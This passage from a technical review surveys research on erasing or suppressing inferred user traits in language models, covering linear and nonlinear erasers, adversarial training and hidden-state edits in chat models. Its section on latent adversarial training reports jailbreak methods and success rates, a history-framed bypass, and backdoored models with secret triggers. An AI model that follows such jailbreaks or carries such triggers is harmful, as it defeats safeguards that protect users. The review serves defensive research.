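It is hard to tell how much of this damage came from losing part of speech itself. Belrose and colleagues also scrubbed the models with SAL, an older linear eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between the numbers in a hidden state. SAL raised LLaMA 7B's score to 3.24, nearly twice its score under LEACE. Both methods target the same linear information, so the extra damage under SAL was a side effect of the method, and some of the damage under LEACE may have been too.

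Part of speech also matters to almost every prediction, whereas user traits such as the writer's age matter to few. Scrubbing age would probably raise the average loss far less than scrubbing part of speech does, but an average over ordinary text could hide serious harm to the few replies where age matters. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower properties that check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

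### Nonlinear erasers and stronger attackers

Kernelised erasure, from 2022, applies the same game as R-LACE to nonlinear functions of the hidden state, which are determined by a formula called a kernel. It worked only partly against the small neural network that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used as an attacker, which still guessed gender correctly from word vectors 64% of the time and race from tweets 80% of the time. A more basic weakness, according to *LEACE*, is that an eraser fitted with one kernel does not protect well against attackers that use another.

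The next methods, FaRM and its 2023 successor KRaM, use the rate-distortion function from data compression, which measures how much space a set of hidden states takes up. If people of the same gender have similar hidden states, an attacker can use that similarity to predict gender. Both methods train a network to push apart the hidden states of people who share the attribute. KRaM also keeps the total space roughly constant, because otherwise the two groups could spread out without mixing. On the tweets, both methods cut the attacker's accuracy on race to 54%. FaRM lowered accuracy at judging whether a tweet was happy or sad by less than a point, and KRaM lowered it by about 3 points.

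Both methods did far more damage on the biographies. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) tested them there alongside its own method, density matching, which searches for a projection that gives the two groups' hidden states the same distribution, not just the same mean. The best version applies LEACE first, and the developer chooses how many of BERT's 768 dimensions to keep.

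In October 2026, Simai and colleagues tested their autoencoder, which erases an attribute while keeping what a decoder needs to rebuild the original hidden state. They compared it with Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues' method for reducing nonlinear dependence. Their attacker had five hidden layers, and they counted its best result from three training runs against each edited set. They note that much earlier work used attackers with a single hidden layer, which can make an eraser look better than it is.

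| Eraser | Attacker | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small network | 99% | 80% |
| FaRM | Small network | 59% | 56% |
| KRaM | Small network | 56% | 51% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | Small network | 54% | 54% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | Small network | 56% | 66% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | Larger network | about 56% | about 56% |
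| Autoencoder | Larger network | about 56% | about 74% |

In 2023, hiding gender from a small network lowered the accuracy of profession predictions by more than 20 points. By late 2026, hiding it about as well from a larger network lowered accuracy by around 6 points. Some loss is unavoidable because the professions have different shares of women and men.

For density matching, Saillenfest and Lemberger had to delete more than 600 further dimensions after LEACE had removed the linear signal to bring the small network's accuracy close to chance. This suggests that LEACE leaves a lot of information behind. They also measured how much effort an attacker needs to learn to predict gender. By this measure, FaRM hid gender better than density matching, although the attacker's final accuracy was higher with FaRM. On tweets, density matching was worse than FaRM and KRaM on both race and sentiment.

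Simai and colleagues found that the older methods in their comparison did worse against the larger, stronger attacker, either losing much more profession accuracy than the autoencoder or leaking considerably more information about gender. On the biographies, three other kinds of attacker guessed gender correctly from the autoencoder's output at most 57% of the time. The autoencoder did less well on newer models. On hidden states from LLaMA-3.2 1B, the attacker still guessed gender correctly about 63% of the time, though profession accuracy stayed at about 81%.

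On the tweets, the choice of attacker mattered more. In one task, a neural network guessed race correctly 53% of the time after erasure. A much simpler method, which looks up the most similar examples and copies their label, reached 57%, a result that testing only with neural networks would have missed.

Simai and colleagues also looked for leftover information without relying on any particular attacker. They measured the statistical dependence between the erased hidden states and race, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to see how much would appear by chance. In samples of 1,000 tweets, they never found more than chance would explain. In samples of 5,000, they found it in 13 of 20 samples for one task and 10 of 20 for the other, while chance alone would produce about one in 20. So the erased hidden states still contained some information about race. A platform with millions of messages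 could easily detect this faint pattern across a population, but guessing one person's race would be much harder.

### Erasing traits without labels

All these methods need examples labelled with the attribute, so a developer who wants to hide users' race or gender must first collect that information. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used what people write about themselves instead of labels. Their data come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users can fill in an "About Me" box.

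The researchers fed each answer and its author's profile text separately to a language model. They found the directions in the answers' hidden states that varied most closely with the profiles, and removed the top 50. A simple classifier then used the edited hidden states to predict whether readers had given an answer a high score. The researchers measured fairness by how much the classifier's success rate differed between groups of authors whose answers had received similar scores.

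On Stack Overflow, the profile method reduced this difference from 11.5 to 2.0 percentage points for authors from different countries, while using the country labels themselves reduced it only to 3.4. For authors with high and low reputation, the profile method reduced it from 8.6 to 0.3. Removing random directions had little effect. These figures are averages over BERT, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

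The method was less consistent elsewhere. On the site about the English language, the difference between countries fell only from 10.1 to 9.4 points. The differences between men and women were often small to begin with, and on Stack Overflow the method slightly increased one of them. The gender labels there are rough because they came from display names.

On the mathematics site, the classifier's accuracy in the country test fell from 61.0% to 57.1%. Half of the answers counted as high-scoring, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier therefore lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

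Profile text may be a better guide than labels because it contains many related clues, such as a job title, a university and a place name. Shao and colleagues found that the information shared between answers and profiles was spread over many directions, with no sharp drop after the first few. This suggests removing a whole user model would take a much larger edit than removing one attribute. The fairness measure doesn't show whether a probe could still read an author's country from the edited hidden states.

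### When probes mislead

A property can be readable from a model's hidden states even if the model doesn't use it. In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, a test that erases a property from the hidden states and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. They erased properties with INLP. Belrose and colleagues later repeated the experiment with LEACE, erasing part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and measuring how well BERT then filled in missing words.

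Erasing part of speech from BERT's representations had only a mild effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Linear probes predict part of speech best at earlier layers, so researchers who relied on them to find where BERT uses it would have looked in the wrong layers.

This can happen because training improves a network's predictions but does little to remove information that no later step needs. A hidden state that encodes one property may also reveal another, as a person's profession partly reveals their gender. A probe can pick up either kind of information.

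Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a model doesn't need a property when it has recovered that property in a later layer. Erasing the property from one layer at a time can't rule this out.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argued in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that removing whatever a probe uses can leave the attribute in place, destroy features that the developer wants to keep, or both. This happens because a probe learns to use anything that predicts the attribute in its training data, including features that are only correlated with it.

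A made-up example shows both failures. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the second is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. In the training data, every woman is a nurse and every man is a surgeon. The first number alone would reveal gender perfectly, but so would the second, and a probe with a penalty on large weights gives them equal weight. Removing the probe's direction has these effects:

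| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Man, surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman, surgeon | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Man, nurse | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

No probe could recover gender from the training data, which contain only female nurses and male surgeons, but the erasure has also removed the difference between nurses and surgeons. It has not changed the representations of female surgeons and male nurses, whom the training data left out, so their gender is as easy to read as before. LEACE would make the same edit if fitted to these data, because it also depends on the correlations in them. The remedy is to include female surgeons and male nurses in the training data. For user models, that would mean finding teenagers who write like pensioners and experts who write like beginners.

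In the part-of-speech experiment, INLP deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions over 20 rounds, while LEACE deleted 17. After INLP, a probe could still identify parts of speech better than guessing. According to Belrose and colleagues, INLP also removes so much unrelated information that applying it to several layers of a language model reduces the output to gibberish.

### From one hidden state to a written reply

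Failures to erase an attribute from frozen hidden states, which researchers take from a finished model and edit separately, carry over to chat models better than successes do. If a small network can recover the attribute from one edited hidden state, a chat model's later layers could in principle learn to do the same. A success is weaker evidence because the test uses a new classifier that can adapt to the edited hidden states, while a chat model's later layers were trained on unedited ones. In a chat model, small errors can also build up from one token to the next.

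Simai and colleagues saw this happen when they used their autoencoder inside Qwen2.5 7B to make its text less toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to the unedited model. Replacing each final hidden state with a rebuilt one raised perplexity from 3.4 to 2,807, which made the text unusable. The same thing happened when they left the toxicity setting unchanged, so the cause was the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. By contrast, a classifier trained on rebuilt versions of the biographies' frozen hidden states identified professions almost as well as one trained on the originals. A larger autoencoder, trained on more positions in each prompt, brought perplexity down to 10.9.

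Adding the difference between a "toxic" and a "non-toxic" reconstruction to the original hidden state produced fluent text. This changes what the model writes but erases nothing, because the original hidden state is still there.

The choice of layer also matters. Simai and colleagues edited the last layer because later layers partly undo edits made earlier in the model. But most of the model's computation happens before the last layer. If the model had already inferred the loan-letter user's age and chosen simpler arguments because of it, editing the last layer would be too late to keep that inference from shaping the letter.

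A further experiment shows that an edit can change a model's output without erasing the attribute. Simai and colleagues gave biographies to Llama-2 7B and tried to switch the gender of the words it would write next. Three simpler editing methods succeeded in 81% to 93% of cases, but a new probe could then identify the person's original gender from the edited hidden states 89% to 99% of the time, compared with 78% before any edit. The edits themselves may have left a trace that the probe could detect, because each depended on the person's original gender. The autoencoder switched the words in 99% of cases and lowered the probe's accuracy to 63%. However, it also reduced profession accuracy from 56% to 50%, and the text became less fluent when the researchers applied the autoencoder to every token.

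## Experiments that train a model against an adversary guessing the attribute

Adversarial training changes a model's weights so that its hidden states stop revealing the attribute, whereas concept erasure edits the hidden states of a finished model. During training, a second network, the adversary, tries to guess the attribute, and the model learns to make it fail. Adversarial training also needs a task that the model should stay good at, while erasure does not, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out in their paper on KRaM.

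### How gradient reversal works

Most of these experiments use a technique that Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced for a different purpose. They wanted an image classifier trained on one kind of picture, such as synthetic images, to work on another kind, so they trained it to compute features that did not reveal which kind of picture it had received. To hide a user attribute, training repeats these steps:

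1. An encoder turns a text into a hidden state.
2. From that hidden state, a task classifier predicts the task label, such as whether a tweet is happy or sad, and the adversary predicts the attribute, such as the writer's age group.
3. The task classifier and the adversary each change their weights to reduce their own errors.
4. The encoder changes its weights to reduce the task classifier's errors and increase the adversary's.

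The fourth step relies on a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes hidden states forward unchanged. Training then works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. At the reversal layer, the software multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ, so the encoder moves in the direction that makes the adversary worse. The whole objective is:

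min over encoder h and task classifier c, max over adversary a, of Σ [ L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(a(h(x)), z) ]

Here x is the text, y the task label, z the attribute and L the loss. The weighting term λ sets how much task performance can be lost to make the attribute harder for the adversary to guess. Suppose raising one encoder weight increases the task loss at a rate of 0.2 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. The objective then changes at a rate of 0.2 − 0.5λ. If λ is 1, the rate is −0.3, so training raises the weight even though this harms task performance. If λ is 0.2, the rate is +0.1, so training lowers the weight.

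The encoder can increase the adversary's loss in two ways, because the average cross-entropy loss has two parts:

adversary's loss = H(z | hidden state) + mismatch

The adversary's loss has two parts. The first is the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once the hidden state is known, which rises when information is removed. The second is the extra loss that arises because the adversary's probabilities differ from the best possible ones. Training can raise this second part alone, without removing information, by making the attribute harder for this particular adversary to predict. The objective rewards an increase in either part equally.

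For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number, 1 for adults and −1 for children, and the adversary has learned that positive numbers mean "adult". If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong about everyone, but the number still distinguishes adults from children perfectly. Once the adversary learns the new rule, the encoder can swap the signs again. Over many swaps, the adversary's accuracy could average 50%, even though anyone who stopped the training and examined the numbers could tell every user's age group.

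In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tried penalising the model whenever the adversary gave a high probability to the attribute's correct value. When the attribute had only two values, the model learned to make the adversary choose the wrong one, and a separate classifier could still recover the attribute.

### What a new classifier recovers

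Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an adversary's failure to guess an attribute means that the attribute has been removed. They used tweets and a small LSTM encoder, a design that predates today's language models. In one dataset the attribute was race (Black or white), which earlier researchers had estimated from each author's location and wording. In the other it was gender or age (18 to 34, or 35 and over), which annotators worked out from users' profiles.

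The encoder had to predict either whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, or whether it had mentioned another user. The researchers first deleted the emojis and usernames. They also balanced the data so that each group was equally common under every task label. Guessing the attribute from the task label alone would therefore be right 50% of the time.

On the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy at guessing race fell to about 50% and stayed there, and it was 49% after 50 rounds of training. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its hidden states. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same tweets, but it guessed race correctly 56% of the time. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, its accuracy was 59.7%. On the mention task, the attacker's accuracy on race was 63.1%, compared with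 71.5% for an encoder trained without an adversary.

The researchers then tried to strengthen the adversary. The table shows how many percentage points the attacker's accuracy was from 50%. The race results come from the emoji task, and the gender and age results from the task about mentions.

| Adversary used in training | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One, standard | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
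| One, larger network (best of five sizes) | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| One, different λ (best of five values) | 6.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Five at once | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Every version reduced the leak without eliminating it, and no single setting was best for all three attributes. The best results also slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice, since a developer would have to choose the setting before knowing how a future attacker would do. Stronger adversarial training made the models worse at their tasks. The lowest leakage for age required a λ of 5, which cut task accuracy from 74.7% to 69.0%. The same λ reduced the emoji classifier to chance accuracy, and with ten adversaries the encoder did not learn its task.

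Attributes are rarely balanced across tasks in real data, so Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment on data in which race and emoji sentiment were correlated. Without an adversary, the attacker was right 73.5% of the time. One standard adversary lowered this to 60.6%, and five lowered it to 58.6%. A single larger adversary was less effective than the standard one, leaving the attacker's accuracy between 63.8% and 69.4%.

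New attackers could recover race, gender and age even from the tweets used to train the encoder, so the problem wasn't that the encoder had learned to hide these attributes only in those tweets. Rare words may be part of the cause. Tweets for which the attackers consistently guessed the author's race correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which they disagreed. Training adjusts how the encoder handles a rare word only a few times, so the word may remain tied to one group.

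An adversary that guesses at chance therefore shows only that this adversary failed at that point in its training, not that the information is gone. An attacker trained later has an advantage because the encoder no longer changes in response to it, and a better attacker might recover more. Kumar and colleagues described a similar error in probe-based removal, where defeating one probe can leave the attribute in place.

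### Whether the leak carries over to new writers

A year later, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, suspected that the attackers had learned quirks of one collection of tweets rather than general signs of age or gender. For example, a word might be more common among young people in a particular dataset but not among young people elsewhere.

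They repeated the gender and age experiments, then tested the attackers on other texts. On tweets by new authors from the original collection, the attackers' accuracy after adversarial training was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age, both significantly better than chance. On a new sample of tweets from 100 authors, accuracy for gender was 52.6%, not significantly better than chance. Accuracy on hotel reviews and other social media was also close to 50%. The clearest exception was age on blogs, at 55.1%.

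Attackers trained on the unprotected encoder did little better on new texts. Their accuracy on age fell from 67.9% within the original collection to about 51% on blogs, reviews and social media. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the original experiments had not established a general gender or age bias in the encoder, with or without the adversary. They also showed 28 people some of the tweets that the attackers had classified most confidently by gender, and the people could not tell men's tweets from women's.

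This is a fair objection to saying that the encoder had learned how men and women write, but it is weaker where privacy is concerned. A platform can train an attacker on its own users, so a pattern specific to those users is enough. Barrett and colleagues also tested old attackers on new texts, so their experiment doesn't show what an attacker trained on the blogs or reviews could have recovered. They did not retest race, which Elazar and Goldberg had found to leak on new tweets. However, those race labels came partly from the wording of the tweets, which makes race unusually easy to recover from the text.

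Barrett and colleagues say their results do not show how well adversarial training works. They recommend testing for leaks on new samples and other kinds of text, which would also make sense for a chatbot's developer.

### Larger encoders and harder tasks

The 2021 method, Adversarial Scrubber, used BERT as its encoder and added a small network, the scrubber, between BERT and the two classifiers. On the same kinds of tweets, a new classifier's accuracy on race fell from 81.2% to 58.2%, while accuracy on the emoji task fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. Accuracy on gender fell from 68.5% to 50.8% with no loss on the task about mentions, and accuracy on age fell from 60.1% to 54.7%. The new classifier could therefore barely detect gender but could still detect race to some extent.

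The paper proves that the training ends without leaking the attribute if certain conditions hold, including that the adversary is strong enough to predict the attribute as accurately as possible. The remaining leak on race suggests that the actual training did not meet those conditions.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also trained against age and gender adversaries together. A new classifier's scores, out of 100, fell from 67 for age and 69 for gender to about 54 for both, where random guessing would score 50, again without hurting performance on the task. This is encouraging for removing several parts of a user model at once. But detecting whether a tweet mentioned someone is a narrow task, and a classifier can discard almost everything else about the text. On the biographies, training BERT to predict occupation with no adversary lowered the score for gender from 99 to 62, and the adversary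 lowered it only a little further, to 57. A chatbot has to answer questions about almost anything, so it can discard far less.

When a task depends on the same features that reveal the attribute, adversarial training can make a model much worse at the task and still fail to hide the attribute. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to predict a Twitter user's age group from a tweet while hiding which of 151 users had written it. Accuracy at predicting age fell from 76.2% to 58.0%, but an attacker could still identify the author 34.3% of the time, compared with 38.5% without adversarial training and 6.9% for always guessing the most common author. Giving the adversary more weight made the age predictions even worse and hid the author little or no better. In a similar experiment on Yelp reviews, giving the adversary more weight made the reviewers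 easier to identify.

Song and Shmatikov also trained a network to convert the protected hidden states back into the ones an unprotected network would have computed from the same text. This raised the attacker's accuracy to 36.6% on the tweets and from 27.3% to 31.4% on the Yelp reviews.

Another of their experiments looked at attributes that a developer has not thought to hide. They trained a network to recognise gender using only photographs of white people's faces, then had an attacker guess race from the network's hidden states for a mixed set of faces. The attacker was right 62% of the time, the same as for a network trained on faces of several races, compared with 43% for guessing without the hidden states. Training against an adversary could not have prevented this, because an adversary cannot learn to guess race from examples in which everyone has the same race. A chatbot's developer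 would likewise need examples of every trait or belief to be hidden, and users' beliefs are too varied to list.

### An experiment on a small chatbot

In *You Don't Know My Favorite Color*, Li, Song and Fan (2022) applied adversarial training to a chatbot built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The training conversations came from people playing assigned characters, described by statements such as "I am a vegan". The researchers matched 4,332 of these statements to things the speakers had said. An attacker then tried to identify the matching statement using only the last layer's hidden state at the end of each message. It succeeded 37.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for always choosing the most common statement.

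The defence added an adversary of the kind described above to the chatbot's ordinary training, along with a term that pushed the adversary towards giving every statement the same probability. Li and colleagues then froze the chatbot and trained a new attacker, which reached only 0.5% accuracy. It gave the same answer about 82% of the time, usually "My favorite color is blue".

| Training | Attacker's accuracy | Perplexity |
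|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.6% | 14.8 |
| With the equal-probability term | 14.4% | 28.9 |
| With the adversary | 0.5% | 18.7 |
| With both | 0.5% | 19.7 |

The defence raised perplexity by about a third, so the chatbot became noticeably worse at predicting what people said next. Li and colleagues nevertheless say the defence barely affected usefulness, because the replies were about as varied and as similar to the human replies as before. Neither measure would show whether the chatbot had become worse at suiting its replies to the user.

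In a coarser test, the researchers grouped the statements into eight topics, such as pets, jobs and music, and withheld three of the topics from the defender. Some information still leaked, as the attacker identified the topic 30.3% of the time, down from 72.4% without the defence but above the 22.7% it would have scored by always choosing the most common topic.

The experiment also protected a last-layer hidden state, which has little effect on most of the reply. A model like GPT-2 uses that state only to predict the next token. To generate later words, it uses the earlier layers' representations of the user's message, which could still contain the user's traits. The attacker did not examine those layers. It also had the same design as the adversary used in training, so a stronger attacker might have recovered more. Many of the traits were nearly explicit in the messages, so the experiment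 was more a test of hiding what people say about themselves than of preventing attribute inference.

This appears to be the closest anyone has come to using an adversary to remove user modelling from a chatbot. No one appears to have published an experiment of this kind on attribute inference in a current chat model, or on belief inference in any chat model.

### Latent adversarial training

Recent work on language models mostly uses an adversary that alters hidden states instead of reading them. In *latent adversarial training*, the adversary changes the hidden states to bring out an unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to behave well anyway. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) used an early version on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Hidden states are convenient to attack because they are lists of numbers that can change gradually,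 whereas a prompt can change only by whole tokens.

That early version looked for any change that spoiled the model's good behaviour. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the adversary aim for a particular bad answer. For a harmful request, each round of training has two steps:

1. Find a small change δ to the hidden states that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible: min over δ of L(model's output given h + δ, harmful answer).
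2. Keep δ in place and adjust the model's weights to make a refusal more likely: min over weights of L(model's output given h + δ, refusal).

h stands for the prompt's hidden states. A limit on the size of δ prevents the adversary from simply overwriting them. The researchers applied changes at four layers spread through the model.

They compared this with ordinary refusal training on Llama-3 8B. To preserve the model's other abilities, they also penalised the model during training when its predictions on harmless conversations differed from the original model's. The last column also includes a similar attack on the model's input vectors.

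| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success, rewritten requests | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Jailbreak success, attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Jailbreak success, optimised string added to the request | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

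The model became harder to jailbreak in every test, but its general knowledge score fell by about 2.6 points. The researchers could still bypass the training with prompts written by hand, such as ones that presented a request as a question about history.

Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment on backdoors is closer to the problem of user modelling. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave badly when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. They used five models with backdoors and assumed the developer knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like but not what triggered it. Ordinary preference training mostly failed to remove the backdoors and strengthened one. Adding latent adversarial training greatly weakened all five and lowered general-knowledge scores by less than one further point. A model that writes worse letters for people who drop apostrophes also changes its behaviour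 in response to a cue, and the developer may not know every such cue.

The method also made unlearning of dangerous knowledge more thorough, though retraining on two examples recovered more than half of the lost performance on average. The researchers say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that the training removes the mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the method was sensitive to the choice of data and layers and to the size of δ.

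*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) extends the method by replacing harmful requests with 66 statements about personality traits and training the model to keep the desired traits while an adversary perturbs its hidden states. Training can therefore target something more abstract than a list of forbidden answers. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) extends the method to use only harmful prompts, without a harmful answer to aim for. It tests separately for general ability and for excessive refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

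A developer could apply latent adversarial training to the loan letter by perturbing the model's hidden states until it wrote the weaker letter it might give someone with little schooling, then training it to write the stronger letter despite the perturbation. This might reduce unequal treatment, but it would not hide the user's schooling from a probe, because the training does not reward the model for making schooling harder to detect. The user's mistake about interest is harder to address. A developer could train the model to resist writing a sales pitch that exploits the mistake, but the model would still have to infer what the user believes to give the honest warning.

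## Experiments that switch off inferred user attributes in chat models

Researchers have hardly tried adversarial training on current chat models, but they have edited the hidden states of several to stop an inferred attribute from affecting the reply. The software makes these edits each time the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can omit them. The edits therefore don't count as removal in the strict sense, but they can show whether a model will stop acting on an attribute, and what else changes when it does.

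### How passing remarks change film recommendations

The most direct test is by Yan and colleagues (August 2026). They had GPT-4o write 50 sets of short conversations, each in several versions on the same topics. In a cued version, each of the user's five messages hinted at one demographic group, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration, using the slang phrase "no cap" or asking about playground games. The neutral version replaced these hints with unremarkable phrases. No version named a group, and all of them ended with the same request for five film recommendations.

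The experiment covered nine groups (Black, Asian and white users, men and women, and four age groups) and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed between versions. They also had GPT-4o label each film by the group it was most associated with, if any. A human annotator using the same definitions agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the race labels and 83% of the gender labels, but only 63% of the age labels, so the age results are less reliable.

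All five models changed their recommendations when given hints that the user was Black or hints that the user was a child, but none did when the hints suggested the user was white. Three of the models changed their recommendations for seven of the nine groups, and Qwen3 8B did so for only four.

The researchers then looked for the cause in the hidden states. They copied a hidden state from the cued conversation into the neutral one, one layer at a time, to find the layers where this moved the model's next word furthest towards its cued answer. At those layers, they measured how far apart the two versions' hidden states were at the end of the request.

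The film lists tended to differ more when the hidden states were further apart. The correlation was 0.87 for Asian cues in Llama-3 8B. For Black cues, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 across the five models and both measures. For white cues, which had no significant effect on the recommendations, it never exceeded 0.34.

This internal signal may reflect the topic of conversation rather than a guess about who the user is. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa might get a film about a Black family because the model is following the topic, and Yan and colleagues say their design can't separate the two explanations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that models struggled to infer users' demographics from their conversations, and that differences in the answers groups received came mainly from what people talked about. Removing the signal may therefore make a model less helpful by causing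 it to ignore some of what the user said.

### Removing the signal

Yan and colleagues tried to remove the signal from three of the models, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They averaged the differences between cued and neutral hidden states to get one direction v for each attribute, then edited the hidden state h at a few layers while the model wrote its recommendations:

new h = h − α (h · v) v

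With α = 1, this is the projection used in linear erasure, which exactly removes the hidden state's component along the direction. Larger values reverse the component's sign. For example, α = 5 changes a component of 2 to −8, which pushes the model away from the cued group instead of leaving it without information.

The conversations in this part of the study contained hints about two attributes, such as race and age, so the researchers could see whether removing one affected the other. They tested three models on three pairs of attributes and removed each attribute in a pair separately, which gave 18 settings.

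In 15 of the 18 settings, with α chosen separately for each, the edit moved the film list away from the one the model gave for the targeted cue alone. This is a lenient test, because almost any edit that changes the list will pass it. Random edits of the same size also changed the lists when α was 5. The evidence is clearer at α = 1. In one Qwen3 8B setting, the real edit moved the list by 0.079 on the plot measure, compared with 0.015 for a random edit.

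A stricter test is to count the films linked to the targeted attribute. Their share fell significantly in seven of the 18 settings at the most effective α, and in only three at α = 1. The table gives the change in that share, in percentage points, for some of the settings. The last column gives the change when the researchers told the model to ignore the attribute instead of altering its hidden states.

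| Model and cues | Attribute removed | Edit, α = 1 | Edit, most effective α | Instruction to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, race and age | Race | −5.9 | −13.0 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, race and gender | Race | −1.9 | −9.2 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B, race and gender | Gender | −0.9 | −16.9 | +2.2 |
| Mistral 7B, gender and age | Gender | −0.5 | −3.9 | +5.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, race and gender | Race | −1.7 | −3.0 | +2.5 |
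| Llama-3 8B, race and gender | Gender | +2.7 | +1.4 | −7.6 |
| Llama-3 8B, race and age | Age | +2.6 | +1.8 | −7.3 |

A fall of 13 points means about two fewer race-linked films in every 15 listed. The largest effect, on gender in Mistral, almost disappears at α = 1, so it came from pushing the model in the opposite direction rather than from deleting what it had inferred.

On the plot measure, the edit did at least as well as the instruction in 16 of the 18 settings, and on Qwen3 8B its effect was up to nine times as large. The instruction sometimes backfired. Telling Mistral to ignore race moved its recommendations slightly towards the stereotype, and telling it to ignore gender raised the share of gender-linked films by 5 points in one setting. But on Llama the instruction was often better. In four settings it cut the share of gender- or age-linked films by 5 to 8 points, while the edit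 did not reduce it. A developer could not assume either method would work on a new model.

### What the edited models could still do

Yan and colleagues checked general ability with 500 multiple-choice questions in five subjects from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points at α = 1 and 2.8 points at α = 5. However, adding the instruction to ignore demographics raised Qwen3 8B's score from 63.4% to 73.4%, which the researchers attribute to a change in the prompt's format. If formatting can move the score by 10 points, MMLU measures ability only roughly. Like MMLU-Pro, it also doesn't test whether a model still adapts to its user.

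The film lists are the only evidence about adapted answers. At α = 1 they still contained five different films and overlapped with the unedited lists by 76% to 89%, but at α = 5 the overlap fell to 39% to 59%. Nobody asked viewers whether the new recommendations were better or worse. For a child they could well be worse, and the researchers warn that suppressing age could remove a useful protection. They did not test explanations, tutoring or advice, where the earlier evidence suggests user modelling matters most.

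The researchers also did not ask the edited models to describe the user, or train a probe on the edited hidden states. Another of their results suggests that a probe could still detect the user's attributes. They tried to reconstruct the combined effect of two cues on a conversation's hidden state from the effects of each cue alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, the result scored about 0.65 when the separate effects came from the same conversation, but only about 0.10 when they came from another conversation with the same kinds of cue. Much of a cue's effect is therefore specific to the conversation, and deleting one average direction would leave that part in place.

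The experiment shows that some models can be made to act less on some attributes, but those attributes may still be readable, and the models may still be able to state them.

### Removing one attribute and keeping another

A developer might want a chatbot to ignore a user's race but still notice that the user is a child, which requires removing one attribute without affecting others. Films linked to the targeted attribute became less common in seven settings, and in three of those, films linked to the other attribute were unaffected. The clearest case was Mistral, where removing gender cut the share of gender-linked films by 16.9 percentage points and changed the share of race-linked films by only 0.4.

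Removal was much less selective in Qwen3 8B. Removing race cut race-linked films by 13.0 points but also cut age-linked films by 10.4. In another setting, removing gender cut gender-linked films by only 3.0 points and age-linked films by 12.8. Similarly, in Belief Self-Distillation, changing one attribute flipped 37% of the model's answers about the others. Yan and colleagues think the directions for different attributes overlap, so deleting one also deletes part of another.

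Removing one attribute can also make another more prominent. When the researchers removed age from Mistral's hidden states in conversations that also hinted at gender, age-linked films fell by 2.4 points and gender-linked films rose by 2.7. Two cues together changed the lists by 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because each list holds only five films.

The result also depends on how researchers find the direction. In one Qwen3 8B setting, switching off age with a direction taken from conversations that stated the user's age reduced age-linked films by 15.5 points, while using the direction taken from hints had no such effect. But in most other comparisons, directions from stated traits had less effect than those from hints. A developer would have to check every combination of model, attribute and method, including attributes the edit was not meant to change.

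### Steering towards an unknown user

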